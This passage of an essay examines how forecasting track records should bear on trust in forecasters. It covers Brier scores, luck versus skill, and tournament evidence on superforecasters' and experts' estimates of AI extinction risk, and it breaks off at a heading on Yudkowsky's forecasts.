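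How far a failure should lower trust in a judge depends on how hard the forecast was. Suppose a good judge would get a bold forecast right 40% of the time and a poor judge 10% of the time. A success is then four times as probable from a good judge, but good judges fail 60% of the time and poor judges 90%, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of only 2/3. For an easy forecast that good judges get right 99% of the time and poor judges 90%, a success is almost no evidence that the judge is good, but a failure is ten times as probable from a poor judge. The table uses the same starting trust of 0.3 and the strong link, so the theory begins at 32%.

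| Type of forecast | Chance of success, good judge and poor judge | Theory after a success | Theory after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 40% and 10% | 45% | 29% |
| Moderate | 80% and 20% | 45% | 24% |
| Easy | 99% and 90% | 33% | 22% |

Therefore, a critic who lists a forecaster's wrong bold predictions without asking how often a good judge would have got them right exaggerates how much they count against the forecaster. But a failure can be excused as bold only if the forecaster presented the prediction as unlikely at the time. If Nora had given the banks a 95% chance of failing and they survived, she could not afterwards claim credit for a long shot.

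A person's error should count against a theory under the same conditions as her success would have counted for it. The judgement that went wrong has to be the one that produced the theory, and the two subjects have to be alike. If most people got the forecast wrong, including those who hold rival theories, the error doesn't favour the rivals. It also matters whether Eva has her own grounds for the theory. Mendeleev was wrong about newtonium, but this gave chemists no reason to doubt the periodic law, because by 1904 they had their own evidence for it and no longer depended on his judgement. Similarly, astronomers who stopped believing in Vulcan did not have to reconsider Neptune, which anyone with a good telescope could see.

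An evaluator who believed a theory mainly because of the predictor has to lower that belief if the predictor's record worsens. If Eva raised the break-up theory from 0.32 to 0.45 because Nora had forecast the bank failures, and Nora then makes a bad mistake about banks in a neighbouring country, Eva has to undo some or all of the increase. She can't call the neighbouring country a different field if she would have counted a correct forecast about it in Nora's favour. If other economists with good records endorse the theory for their own reasons, she should withdraw only the part of her belief that came from Nora.

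## Telling skill from luck in a forecasting record

Eva assumed that Nora's whole record was four times as probable if Nora judges well as if she doesn't, and the rest of the example followed from that ratio. To get such a ratio for a real person, an evaluator has to score the person's forecasts and then work out how likely someone with less skill would be to earn the same score.

### Scoring a forecast

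A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days in some city, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

In 1950 Glenn Brier published a score for weather forecasts that also depends on how well the forecaster tells one day from another. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, write it as

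$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{C} (f_i - o_i)^2$$

where $C$ is the number of possible outcomes, $f_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Suppose Nora gives a bank a 70% chance of failing, and therefore a 30% chance of surviving, and it fails. Her score is

$$(0.7 - 1)^2 + (0.3 - 0)^2 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$$

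If the bank had survived, she would have scored 0.98. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. (Many writers count only one of the two terms on yes-or-no questions, which halves all these figures.)

The forecaster who says 30% every morning averages 0.42, where lower scores are better. A colleague who is just as well calibrated but says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest averages 0.18. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. If she believes that something has a 70% chance, she can expect to score 0.42 by saying so and 0.50 by saying 90%, the same as she would by saying 50%. Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if forecasters can expect their best result only by reporting the probability they believe.

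Brier scores on different questions aren't comparable, because some questions are easier than others. In the tournament that Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied, people chose which questions to answer and when, and forecasts became more accurate as a question's closing date approached. Someone could have earned a good average by answering easy questions late. The researchers therefore compared each forecaster with others who had answered the same question, and adjusted for the time remaining. Commentators outside tournaments seldom answer the same questions as anyone else, so their Brier scores are hard to interpret even when calculated correctly.

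### How many forecasts are enough

The simplest method is to count only right and wrong answers. Suppose Eva thinks Nora is equally likely to be a forecaster who gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right or one who gets 60% right. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of 70% by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If Nora gets seven out of ten right, the odds move from even to about 1.24 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

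To find out how many questions Eva needs, we can take logarithms, so that the evidence from each question adds up. If Nora really is right 70% of the time, each question adds on average

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.0216$$

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, and 3.00 divided by 0.0216 is about 139. So Eva needs about 140 independent questions. A columnist who makes ten checkable forecasts a year would take 14 years to make that many.

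Even 140 questions are enough only on average. Nearly half of all 70% forecasters would still fall short of 20 to 1 after that many. About 12% would get 91 or fewer right, and at 91 the evidence no longer favours 70% over 60%.

| Forecaster's real accuracy | Accuracy to rule out | Questions needed for 20 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 70% | 50% | 36 |
| 70% | 60% | 139 |
| 60% | 50% | 149 |
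| 70% | 65% | 532 |

In Maher's coin case, thirty correct calls were enough to overcome odds of a million to one because a perfect method is so much better than guessing. Real forecasters differ much less in skill, and the number of questions needed to detect a difference rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

Short records also produce most of the best and worst scores, because luck has less time to even out. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta evaluated the economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasting survey in 2002, it noted that those with superior records tended to have forecast for only a short period. A former participant in the survey quoted this in The Washington Times (2006).

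The 140 questions also have to be independent, and questions that depend on the same event aren't. Suppose Nora correctly forecasts that ten banks will fail, and all ten failures depended on whether foreign lenders withdrew their money. A good judge might be four times as likely as a poor one to get one such forecast right. If Eva multiplied by 4 for every bank, she would raise the odds that Nora is a good judge by a factor of more than a million, even though Nora had been right about only one thing.

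Most related questions overlap only partly. For questions that come in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the results within a group, statisticians use the approximation

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 140 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the record is about as informative as 25 independent questions. Nobody knows this correlation for a commentator's forecasts, but an evaluator can at least ask how many of the forecasts would have failed together if one assumption had been wrong.

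### A thousand commentators

Howson's computers that print coin tosses have a human counterpart. If 1,000 commentators each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, each has one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.62$$

So a newspaper that searches for someone with a perfect record will probably find one even if nobody has any skill. If one of the thousand is right 90% of the time, the chance of finding a perfect record rises only to about 75%. Finding a perfect record is therefore poor evidence that anyone in the crowd is skilled.

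A perfect record is evidence that its holder is skilled, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common skill is. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of answering all ten yes-or-no questions correctly, about 357 times the chance of someone guessing at random. If one commentator in a thousand is that good and the rest are guessing, someone with a perfect record has a 26% chance of being skilled. If one in a hundred is that good, the chance is 78%. An evaluator who starts with a sensible estimate of how rare skill is doesn't need to adjust further for the number of commentators.

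That holds only if she sees the whole record. Suppose each guesser makes 20 forecasts and mentions only the successes. About 59% of them will have at least ten successes, so each of those can show ten correct forecasts and no mistakes. She can't correct for this unless she finds out how many forecasts each guesser made.

Competition makes it harder to infer skill from success. One model reviewed in *A normative theory of luck* assumes that winning against strong rivals requires excessive risk-taking. Under that assumption, the winners' expected merit stops rising beyond a certain level of success, and an observer can infer mostly that they took large risks.

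### Successful long shots

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, made the stronger claim that accurately predicting an extreme event may be a sign of *poor* forecasting ability. They derived this claim from a formal model, then tested it in two laboratory experiments and on the *Wall Street Journal* survey.

The survey data covered July 2002 to July 2005. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) reported that they included roughly 50 economists. Denrell and Fang classed an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% higher or lower than the economists' average prediction, and counted how often each economist had correctly forecast one. Economists who did so more often were less accurate overall. In an interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst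 overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

The study also describes Sung Won Sohn, who visited a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people must have money to spend and forecast high inflation when others expected it to be low. He was right and ranked first in the survey, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

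According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang's explanation is that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. They make so many that some come true, while careful forecasters rarely make one. Maher allowed for this failure, in which guessers are more willing to make forecasts than people with a method.

Suppose an extreme outcome occurs in one year out of ten. A careful forecaster predicts it in 10% of the years when it occurs and 2% of the years when it doesn't. A reckless forecaster predicts it 20% of the time, whether or not it is going to occur.

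| | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an extreme forecast in a given year | 2.8% | 20% |
| Makes an extreme forecast that comes true | 1% | 2% |
| Share of extreme forecasts that come true | 36% | 10% |

A reckless forecaster is twice as likely as a careful one to make a correct extreme forecast. If Eva initially thinks a commentator is equally likely to be careful or reckless, an extreme forecast should lower her probability that the commentator is careful to 12% before anyone knows the outcome. If the forecast then succeeds, that probability should rise to 33%. So Denrell overstates when he says in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". In this example, a commentator whose bold prediction succeeds is more likely to be careful than one whose bold prediction fails, but less likely than one who never made a bold prediction.

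The evidence from the survey is weaker than its fame suggests. A critic on the finance blog Daily Speculations reports a correlation of 0.53 between successful extreme calls and average error, but objects that the data cover only three years and that the measure partly guarantees the result. The second objection is partly right, because most outcomes are near the average forecast, so someone who often strays far from it will usually have larger errors. But Denrell and Fang propose the same mechanism, so the objection mainly shows that their finding isn't surprising.

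Their choice to measure ability by average accuracy matters more, because that measure gives a missed financial crisis no more weight than an equal error in a quiet quarter. Someone worried about crises might reasonably prefer a forecaster who has a poor average but predicts crises more often than expected by chance.

Keohane applied the study to Nouriel Roubini, the economist who warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a recession. Roubini later predicted that governments would have to close the markets in October 2008, that oil would stay below $40 through 2009 (it ended the year just under $80), and that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 (it closed above 1,115). Keohane suggests that Roubini's foresight may be no better than the average person's. The list doesn't support so harsh a verdict, because all three forecasts assumed that the crisis would get much worse than it did, which makes them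 closer to one mistake than three. They still arguably cancel much of the credit for 2006, which was also a single success.

### How far skill lasts

If success were all luck, people who did well in one period would do no better than others in the next. Forecasting tournaments can test this, because many people answer the same questions and someone other than the forecasters scores the answers.

The best known is the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others ran as part of a tournament for the research agency of the American intelligence services. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. They found that accuracy was partly skill, and that past performance reliably predicted future performance. The project chose its "superforecasters" by their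 rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). The table above suggests that this is long enough to tell good forecasters from guessers, but not from forecasters who are nearly as good.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu measured persistence within a single season of a later tournament, which ran from March to November 2018. They divided its 188 questions into the 94 that closed first and the 94 that closed later, and calculated the accuracy of 326 forecasters on each set. Depending on how they measured accuracy, the correlation between the two sets was between 0.36 and 0.40. (It would be 0 if accuracy were all luck, and 1 if everyone's relative standing stayed the same.)

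A correlation of 0.4 means that someone two standard deviations above average in the first set, roughly the top 2%, could expect to be 0.8 standard deviations above average in the second, still better than about 79% of the field. She has skill, but more than half of her initial lead was luck.

These correlations probably understate how stable skill is, because the records were short. Participants answered about 14 questions each on average, though a few answered many more. Extrapolating to two full seasons of 188 questions with the usual formula for lengthening a test gives a correlation of 0.53 to 0.57 between the seasons, assuming people's skill doesn't change from one year to the next.

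In the same tournament, education and tests of intelligence and thinking style helped predict who would be accurate before there were any results. Once about 20 questions had closed, past performance, which included both activity and accuracy, became the better predictor. Until about 40 had closed, the number of forecasts people made, including revisions, predicted their later accuracy better than their accuracy so far. An evaluator with a short record may therefore learn more from how often a forecaster reconsiders than from how often she has been right. This changes with longer records, and Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) conclude in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy.

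The questions in the 2018 tournament stayed open for 68 days on average, and forecasters knew from the start how the organisers would decide them. For one question, the organisers would use the World Health Organization's statements to determine whether it had declared an international health emergency before 1 September 2018. Most public forecasts have much less clearly defined deadlines and criteria for judging the outcome.

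### Who keeps the score

People remember hits better than misses. In Denrell and Fang's follow-up experiments, participants remembered people who made wild bets for the bets that paid off, though these people were on average the worst predictors. Memory can also be unfair to sensible forecasters. Denrell's example is the people who thought Elvis or the Beatles would fail. The evidence at the time probably supported them, but critics dug up their remarks once the performers were famous, and nobody digs up the same remark about a band that did fail.

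Vague wording makes success easier to claim, and so weaker evidence of good judgement. In the earlier example, a bold forecast that came true multiplied the odds that Nora had good judgement by 4. Suppose she had instead said that the banks faced "serious trouble". Almost any bad year would fit that description, so a good judge might be able to claim success 85% of the time and a poor judge 70% of the time. Success would then multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

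A forecast without a probability can be hard to score. Someone who says the banks "could" fail isn't wrong if they survive, but will seem perceptive if they fail. An evaluator who assigns a probability afterwards will be influenced by what happened. If the forecast also has no deadline, it can never count as wrong.

Forecasters who judge their own forecasts can overstate their skill. Suppose Nora has made 140 forecasts and a neutral judge would find 84 of them correct, or 60%. The outcome is debatable for 28 of the forecasts. The neutral judge would count 17 of these as correct, but Nora counts all 28, which raises her total to 95, or 68%. The neutral count favours a true accuracy of 60% over 70% by about 24 to 1, while her own count favours 70% over 60% by more than 5 to 1. If she kept grading as generously, a longer record would make the error worse, because the apparent evidence for 70%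 would grow.

She need not be dishonest to do this. Dellsén argues that predictors have a motive to get the results they predicted, while accommodators can simply change their theories. This argument also covers self-deception. Dellsén's main cases are frauds, but he also discusses René Blondlot, who announced in 1903 that he had discovered a new radiation, N-rays. More than 40 French scientists then reported seeing the effect, although N-rays don't exist. Blondlot and at least some of the others seem to have believed what they reported.

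Doubts about data weaken the theory that rests on them. If an evaluator becomes more or less sure of a fact $E$ without being certain of it, a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives her new probability for a theory $T$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(T) = P(T \mid E)\,P_{\text{new}}(E) + P(T \mid \neg E)\,P_{\text{new}}(\neg E)$$

In the first example above, $T$ implied $E$, and learning $E$ raised the probability of $T$ from 10% to 31%. If the evaluator is only 80% sure that the report of $E$ is accurate, the probability of $T$ is 0.8 × 31%, or about 25%. Dellsén thinks this advantage of accommodation can coexist with the advantages of prediction that Maher and others describe.

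The first step of Dellsén's argument about scientists and their measurements also applies to self-graded forecasts. A forecaster who grades her own results has committed herself to a prediction and also reports the outcome, so she has the same motive to manipulate the results as a scientist who has made a prediction. According to Dellsén, the most common way of manipulating data is to leave out measurements that don't fit, which is much like leaving out failed forecasts.

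The argument is weaker for outcomes that anyone can look up, such as whether a bank closed. Dellsén makes an exception for data that other researchers could very easily check, since it would be foolish to lie about them. The danger lies in judgements that a reader can't easily check, such as whether a partial rescue counts as a failure or whether a forecast that came true a year late was right. The argument also doesn't show that someone who explains events afterwards is a better forecaster. Her facts may be more trustworthy because she had no forecast to defend, but she has no forecasting record to judge.

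Handing the grading to someone else helps only if that person is neutral. Friends and colleagues share the forecaster's motive to some extent (Scott Alexander was on Kokotajlo's new team when he praised the 2021 post), and an opponent has the opposite motive. Without a neutral judge, an evaluator can set aside the debatable cases. That leaves Nora with 112 forecasts, 67 of them correct, and the evidence favours 60% over 70% by about 14 to 1.

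## Whether short-range accuracy supports long-range risk estimates

Even a record scored by a neutral judge usually covers only the near future. The superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project earned their title within a single season. People arguing about AI often cite records like theirs to support estimates for the year 2100, including estimates of events that have never happened. In the formula for Nora's theory, doing so assumes that good short-range judges are also more likely than other people to be right about the distant future.

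The best evidence on this assumption comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran it from June to October 2022. People already rely on the tournament's estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats them as "the gold standard" for the risk of future biological catastrophes, while allowing that they may be wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander conceded that the organisers couldn't offer much financial incentive on such questions, but thought that at some point one has to trust reasonable people with good track records to be smart and honest.

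### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. (The post on AI risk by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table has answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two figures are probably swapped.) Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged expert and superforecaster teams, and everyone revised their forecasts again. Some of the 172 questions were about the next two years, and others were about 2030, 2050 or 2100.

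The groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median estimate among 29 AI experts was 3%, about eight times as high. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, although the organisers paid participants for arguments that persuaded others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians sharing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do so more freely when the answer is decades away. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts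 about the long run but not the short run.

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the institute's report comparing the groups. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. Among the superforecaster and expert groups, the gap between the most and least accurate was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

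Both groups expected much less AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
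| Best AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose Eva began undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single result favours the experts' view by only two to four to one. If the results were independent, she could multiply the four ratios and favour that view by about 65 to 1.

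The experts' lead on AI doesn't mean they are better forecasters in general, because they were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

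Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Anyone who expects little to happen tends to score well on such questions, even someone who would not recognise an exception, so a good score is less reassuring when the worry is about an exception. The median forecast of the whole group was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

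### What the missed benchmarks imply

People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. The tournament's follow-up survey provides some evidence on how the two are related. It asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070.

| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (about 20) |
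|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about timing | 0.225% | 2% |
| If general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

These figures differ from the earlier ones because only some participants answered the survey, and it defined extinction slightly differently. If the missed benchmarks had convinced every superforecaster that general AI would arrive by 2070, their median would have risen to about 1%, more than four times as high as before but still only a sixth of the experts' figure. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after such systems exist, and the benchmark results provide almost no evidence about that.

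Eva might draw a harsher conclusion, that superforecasters who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance don't understand AI well enough for their 1% to mean much. But discredit, like credit, carries over only between similar judgements. Guessing how fast test scores will rise is a different task from guessing whether a very capable system would kill everyone, and someone could easily be bad at the first and good at the second. The experts' forecast wasn't much better, since they gave the same result only 8.6%.

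The institute now surveys a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes the same two kinds of forecast. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Yet in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree that general AI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert puts it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The panel's demanding definition requires a system to outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

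The experts underestimated progress on the benchmarks, which is a reason to move those dates earlier. How much earlier is unclear, because high scores on tests may come well before the ability to do every office job. The 2050 date might be about right if the panel underestimated only progress on tests, but it would be badly wrong if the panel also underestimated progress toward doing office jobs. The record so far doesn't show which is true.

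### Are the accurate forecasters less worried?

If accuracy over two or three years were a guide to the long run, we might expect the most accurate participants in the tournament to lean towards one side of the argument about extinction. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

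This result rules out a strong relationship between skill and worry, but not a weak one. With 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation of about 0.15 or more in either direction about 5% of the time, so anything smaller doesn't count as statistically significant. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If it were about as repeatable as in the 2018 tournament, where accuracy in the two halves of a season correlated at about 0.4, noise would reduce any real correlation to about 63% of its true size. A true correlation of 0.2 would then appear as roughly 0.13, and a study of this size would usually miss it.

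For Eva, even a true zero would mean only that weighting people by accuracy gives almost the same answer as counting everyone equally. It would not make accurate people's estimates worthless. As with Nora and Omar, but on a larger scale, there are good forecasters on both sides, so their records can't show which side is right. The institute says that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

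Forecasters with good records can also disagree about AI risk. A commenter on the institute's 2023 post, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, observed that several forecasters whom Alexander had singled out for strong results in his own contests, including the small team Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter reasonably cautioned that the sample was tiny and that the pattern might reflect shared social circles. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* includes a comparison of 13 Samotsvety forecasters with the tournament's 88 superforecasters. Both groups have good forecasting records, so the comparison uses other reasons to weigh their estimates. It cites sample size and incentives in favour of the superforecasters, and says in favour of Samotsvety that they had probably spent longer on the subject and probably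 knew more about the technology.

The experts and superforecasters may also differ in ways that affect their estimates. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the gap between 3% and 0.38% partly reflects who took part, and it might shrink with a broader sample of experts.

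### Predicting other people's forecasts

Nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100, so the organisers needed another way to reward careful forecasts on those questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy is so slow. The organisers instead used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. They rewarded the participants who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately.

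People who were good at this gave lower estimates of the risk from every source. For extinction from AI by 2100, the best fifth of the superforecasters (16 people) had a median estimate of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that group had only five people, so its median is the middle person's answer.

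This is evidence for the lower figures if people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers also tend to be good at forecasting events. The institute says there is evidence that the two skills are correlated over short periods, but that nobody yet knows whether they are over long ones. It also reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting each other; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with one another rather than skill at predicting the future.

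People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with an unusually high estimate who assumes this will predict others' estimates badly, even if their own is right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That can't be the whole explanation, since the best predictors among the superforecasters gave estimates well below the middle of their own group. Still, a method that rewards people for knowing the prevailing opinion can't show that the opinion is correct. In 1860 it would have rewarded astronomers for knowing how many of their colleagues believed in Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

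### Nuclear forecasts after 25 years

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over decades, because it means collecting them and then waiting that long for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts they had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had asked how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders and about nuclear war. They chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

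The specialists did well on nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters, educated people with different specialities, gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' average Brier score, on the version that runs from 0 to 1, worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, while the others' worsened from 0.03 to 0.08. Always predicting the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.10 at 25 years.

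On borders, specialists were no better than anyone else at any time range, and both groups' scores reached 0.15 at 25 years. The contrast between the two subjects matters more for arguments about AI than either result alone, because the forecasters had similar education and answered similar questions in the same hour or two. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear engineering sets clearer limits on who can build a bomb than political science does on which countries will break up. It is hard to say which of these subjects the long-run effects of AI resemble more.

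The success is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Only three countries crossed the nuclear threshold in the whole period: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so the specialists were arguably right about only two separate events. There were four specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and the probability scale went up in steps of 10%, which led people to answer zero 65% of the time. The researchers acknowledge most of these faults and say it would be unwise to draw sweeping conclusions.

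The nuclear war questions come closest to the problem of extinction. Proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a lower probability than the other forecasters did over 10 years (5% against 13%) and 25 years (11% against 18%). There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. But their estimates were almost the same as the others' for 50 years (29% against 30%) and 100 years (40% against 42%). Tetlock and colleagues therefore conclude that knowing who forecasts well cannot reduce uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097. As in the later finding about AI, the people with the better record did not hold a distinctive view about the far future.

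The specialists' better score on nuclear war is only weak evidence that their estimates were more accurate. Their figures gave an 89% chance of no nuclear war until 2022, and the others' figures gave 82%, so 25 years without one favours the specialists by only 1.09 to 1. A nuclear war in that period would have favoured the others by 1.6 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues warn that top forecasters are one ill-timed war away from losing their reputation.

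### Can anyone have a record on extinction?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took this objection much further in an essay titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An estimate can be based on how often similar events have happened, but there are no similar events for extinction by AI. Engineers can derive an estimate for a bridge from well-tested theory, but there is no such theory for this risk. That leaves personal judgement, which we normally trust because of the person's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can have such a record for rare and unprecedented events, because skill at forecasting them can't be measured.

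The arithmetic supports them. If humanity survives until 2100, the odds between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3% will move towards the superforecasters by a factor of 1.03. By the method used earlier for Nora's forecasts, if the lower figure is right, Eva would need on average about 160 independent questions of this kind to favour it by 20 to 1. There is only one such question, and she could not score it if humanity went extinct.

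Ordinary scoring also does little to discourage mistakes about small risks. A forecaster who says 3% when the real chance is 0.38% worsens their expected Brier score by about 0.0014, on a scale from 0 to 2. The penalty for the opposite mistake is also small. If the catastrophe happened, a forecaster who had said 0.38% would score 1.98, and one who had said 3% would score 1.88. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such risks because it heavily penalises people who give tiny probabilities to things that happen. That would improve the incentives, but there would still be few catastrophes to score.

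Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. According to a comment on the institute's 2023 post, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. An employee of the institute replied that tournament participants were probably less affected, since the experts had already thought about extinction and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but it is a guess. Feedback would eventually expose such an error in forecasts of next month's inflation, but not in estimates of extinction risk.

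Tetlock and colleagues had already answered this kind of scepticism. They argued that giving good forecasters no weight implies certainty that some sudden break has made the past useless as a guide, and that people who are certain of such things tend to forecast badly. This is right, but it shows only that the weight should be above zero. The evidence from the tournament and the nuclear forecasts suggests that the weight should be small.

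A more practical reply is that Eva can test how people handle small probabilities on questions whose answers become known. If someone makes several thousand forecasts of 1%, about events such as the failure of a particular bank this year, she can check whether roughly one in a hundred comes true. This would catch people who say 1% when they mean "I can't exclude it". It would not show that they understand AI, because skill may carry over very little, as with the specialists who were good on bombs and ordinary on borders. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against treating any single figure as a measurement, whether that figure is a confident 0.0001% or a confident 20%.

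The remaining hope is to find nearer events on which the two sides disagree. This is hard because the tournament's most and least worried participants gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, and Eva can't learn who is right from an outcome that both sides expected. A later study by the institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the others at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for the same purpose and produced 75 questions.

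One question from the original tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds shift by a factor of 9 towards the experts' view of how fast AI is developing, but if he doesn't, they shift by a factor of only 1.09 towards the superforecasters' view. Neither outcome would be much evidence about whether such a system is likely to kill anyone.

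## The records of people who warn about AI risk

The tournament compared groups, but many people judge AI risk by how much they trust a few well-known individuals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton have all warned that AI could end in catastrophe, and they made earlier forecasts that we can now check.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

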